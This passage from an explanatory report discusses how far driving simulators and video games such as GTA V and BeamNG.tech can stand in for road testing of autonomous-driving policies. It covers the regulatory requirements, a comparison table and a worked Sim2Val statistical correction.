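In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, a neural network that generates what several of a car's sensors would record. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat the announcement as a description of capabilities, not independent validation. They note that a learned simulator can match its recordings well and still go wrong when the car leaves the recorded path. In the bend, the car would leave that path as it begins to run wide, when the tester most needs accurate images. They suggest checking the images from new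 viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Xiaomi's comparison with real vehicles is more direct, though limited, evidence that a learned simulator can rank real performance.

General Motors uses a simulator to study how people react in a car. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (Associated Press, in The Vindicator, 2026) describes volunteers who sit in a real car, such as a Cadillac Lyriq, surrounded by a simulated world, while researchers record their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress. The company is preparing a system for 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road, and in one simulated drive a researcher played Candy Crush on a tablet in the car.

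GM's tests include the human driver. A commercial game could show whether a driving policy keeps to its lane, but not how quickly a person who has been playing with a tablet notices that the car needs help. Volunteers in GM's setup know they cannot be hurt, so they may not react as they would at 100 km/h on a motorway. The Associated Press gives no figures on this.

### What regulators and safety raters ask

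In 2017 there were no detailed rules on how far simulated miles could count towards approval. In February of that year, Gill Pratt, who headed the Toyota Research Institute, told a subcommittee of the US Congress that simulation should be an acceptable equivalent to road testing, with validation afterwards.

United Nations guidelines from 2023 take a similar position. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. For example, a team that has checked its simulator only on dry bends at 50 km/h should explain why its results can be trusted for a wet bend at 70 km/h. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) also require manufacturers that rely on virtual tests to show that their simulation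 tools are credible.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars, has a protocol for virtual testing. It requires a qualified simulation model and physical tests to verify the results. Within set procedures, it also permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives the exact positions of other road users instead of having to find them in an image. This is reasonable for checking whether a car brakes or steers correctly once it has a hazard's position but, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the car would have detected the hazard.

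The table compares GTA V and BeamNG.tech with these requirements. The last row is a recommendation from the 2026 review, not a rule.

| Requirement | GTA V | BeamNG.tech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare virtual and physical tests | No published comparison of the same driver | A short physics check with a small car, but no matched verdicts |
| Justify use beyond the scenarios compared | No comparison to extend | The check covered flat tiles, so wet roads and higher speeds need separate evidence |
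| Qualify the model of the car | Fictional cars, with physics code that testers can't inspect | Testers could model a particular car, but would have to measure it and check the match |
| Supply exact positions for idealised perception | Possible through a mod, without official support | Available through the official interface |
| Reconsider the evidence after an update | Updates can break the tools, and old versions may be hard to obtain | Possible if the team records its versions and repeats the affected physical tests |

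On the published evidence, neither game meets the requirements. BeamNG.tech mainly lacks measurements that a team with a car and a track could make. GTA V has the further problem that its publisher never agreed to support this use. Its city would also help less than it seems, because a test with idealised perception doesn't use the graphics. Such a test depends on how the cars move, which nobody has checked in GTA V.

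It is less clear how close the match has to be. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for research to turn the general aims into measurable limits for particular claims. ASAM, a standards organisation, has a project on how companies should exchange information about simulation quality, but had not released a standard from it by October 2026.

### Combining a few track runs with many simulated ones

A simulator can be useful without being right every time. Sim2Val, a method mentioned in the 2026 review, uses paired runs to correct an estimate of real performance. It relies on control variates, a standard statistical technique.

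Suppose a team picks 50 bends at random from a set of 5,000. The policy drives all 5,000 in the simulator and the chosen 50 on a track as well. It fails 6 of the 50 on the track (12%). In the simulator it fails 10 of the same 50 (20%), including all six real failures, but only 15% of the full set. The chosen bends were therefore probably harder than average, and 12% is too pessimistic. The corrected estimate is

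real rate on the 50 − β × (simulated rate on the 50 − simulated rate on all 5,000).

The best value of β is the difference between how often the policy really fails after a simulated failure and after a simulated pass. Here that is 6/10 − 0/40 = 0.6, so the estimate becomes

12% − 0.6 × (20% − 15%) = 9%.

Adding the simulator shrinks the variance of the estimate to about 1 − ρ² of its former size, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real verdicts. In this example ρ is about 0.74, so the 50 track runs give about as precise an estimate as 110 would without a simulator. If simulated and real verdicts were uncorrelated, the simulator would add no precision.

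A team could do this with BeamNG.tech despite the game's false alarms, because the track runs measure how often they occur. The team would still have to make those runs, and with only six real failures the correction would be rough. It would also apply only to the kinds of bend in the sample. If all 50 track runs took place on dry asphalt, they could not correct the simulator's errors on a wet road.
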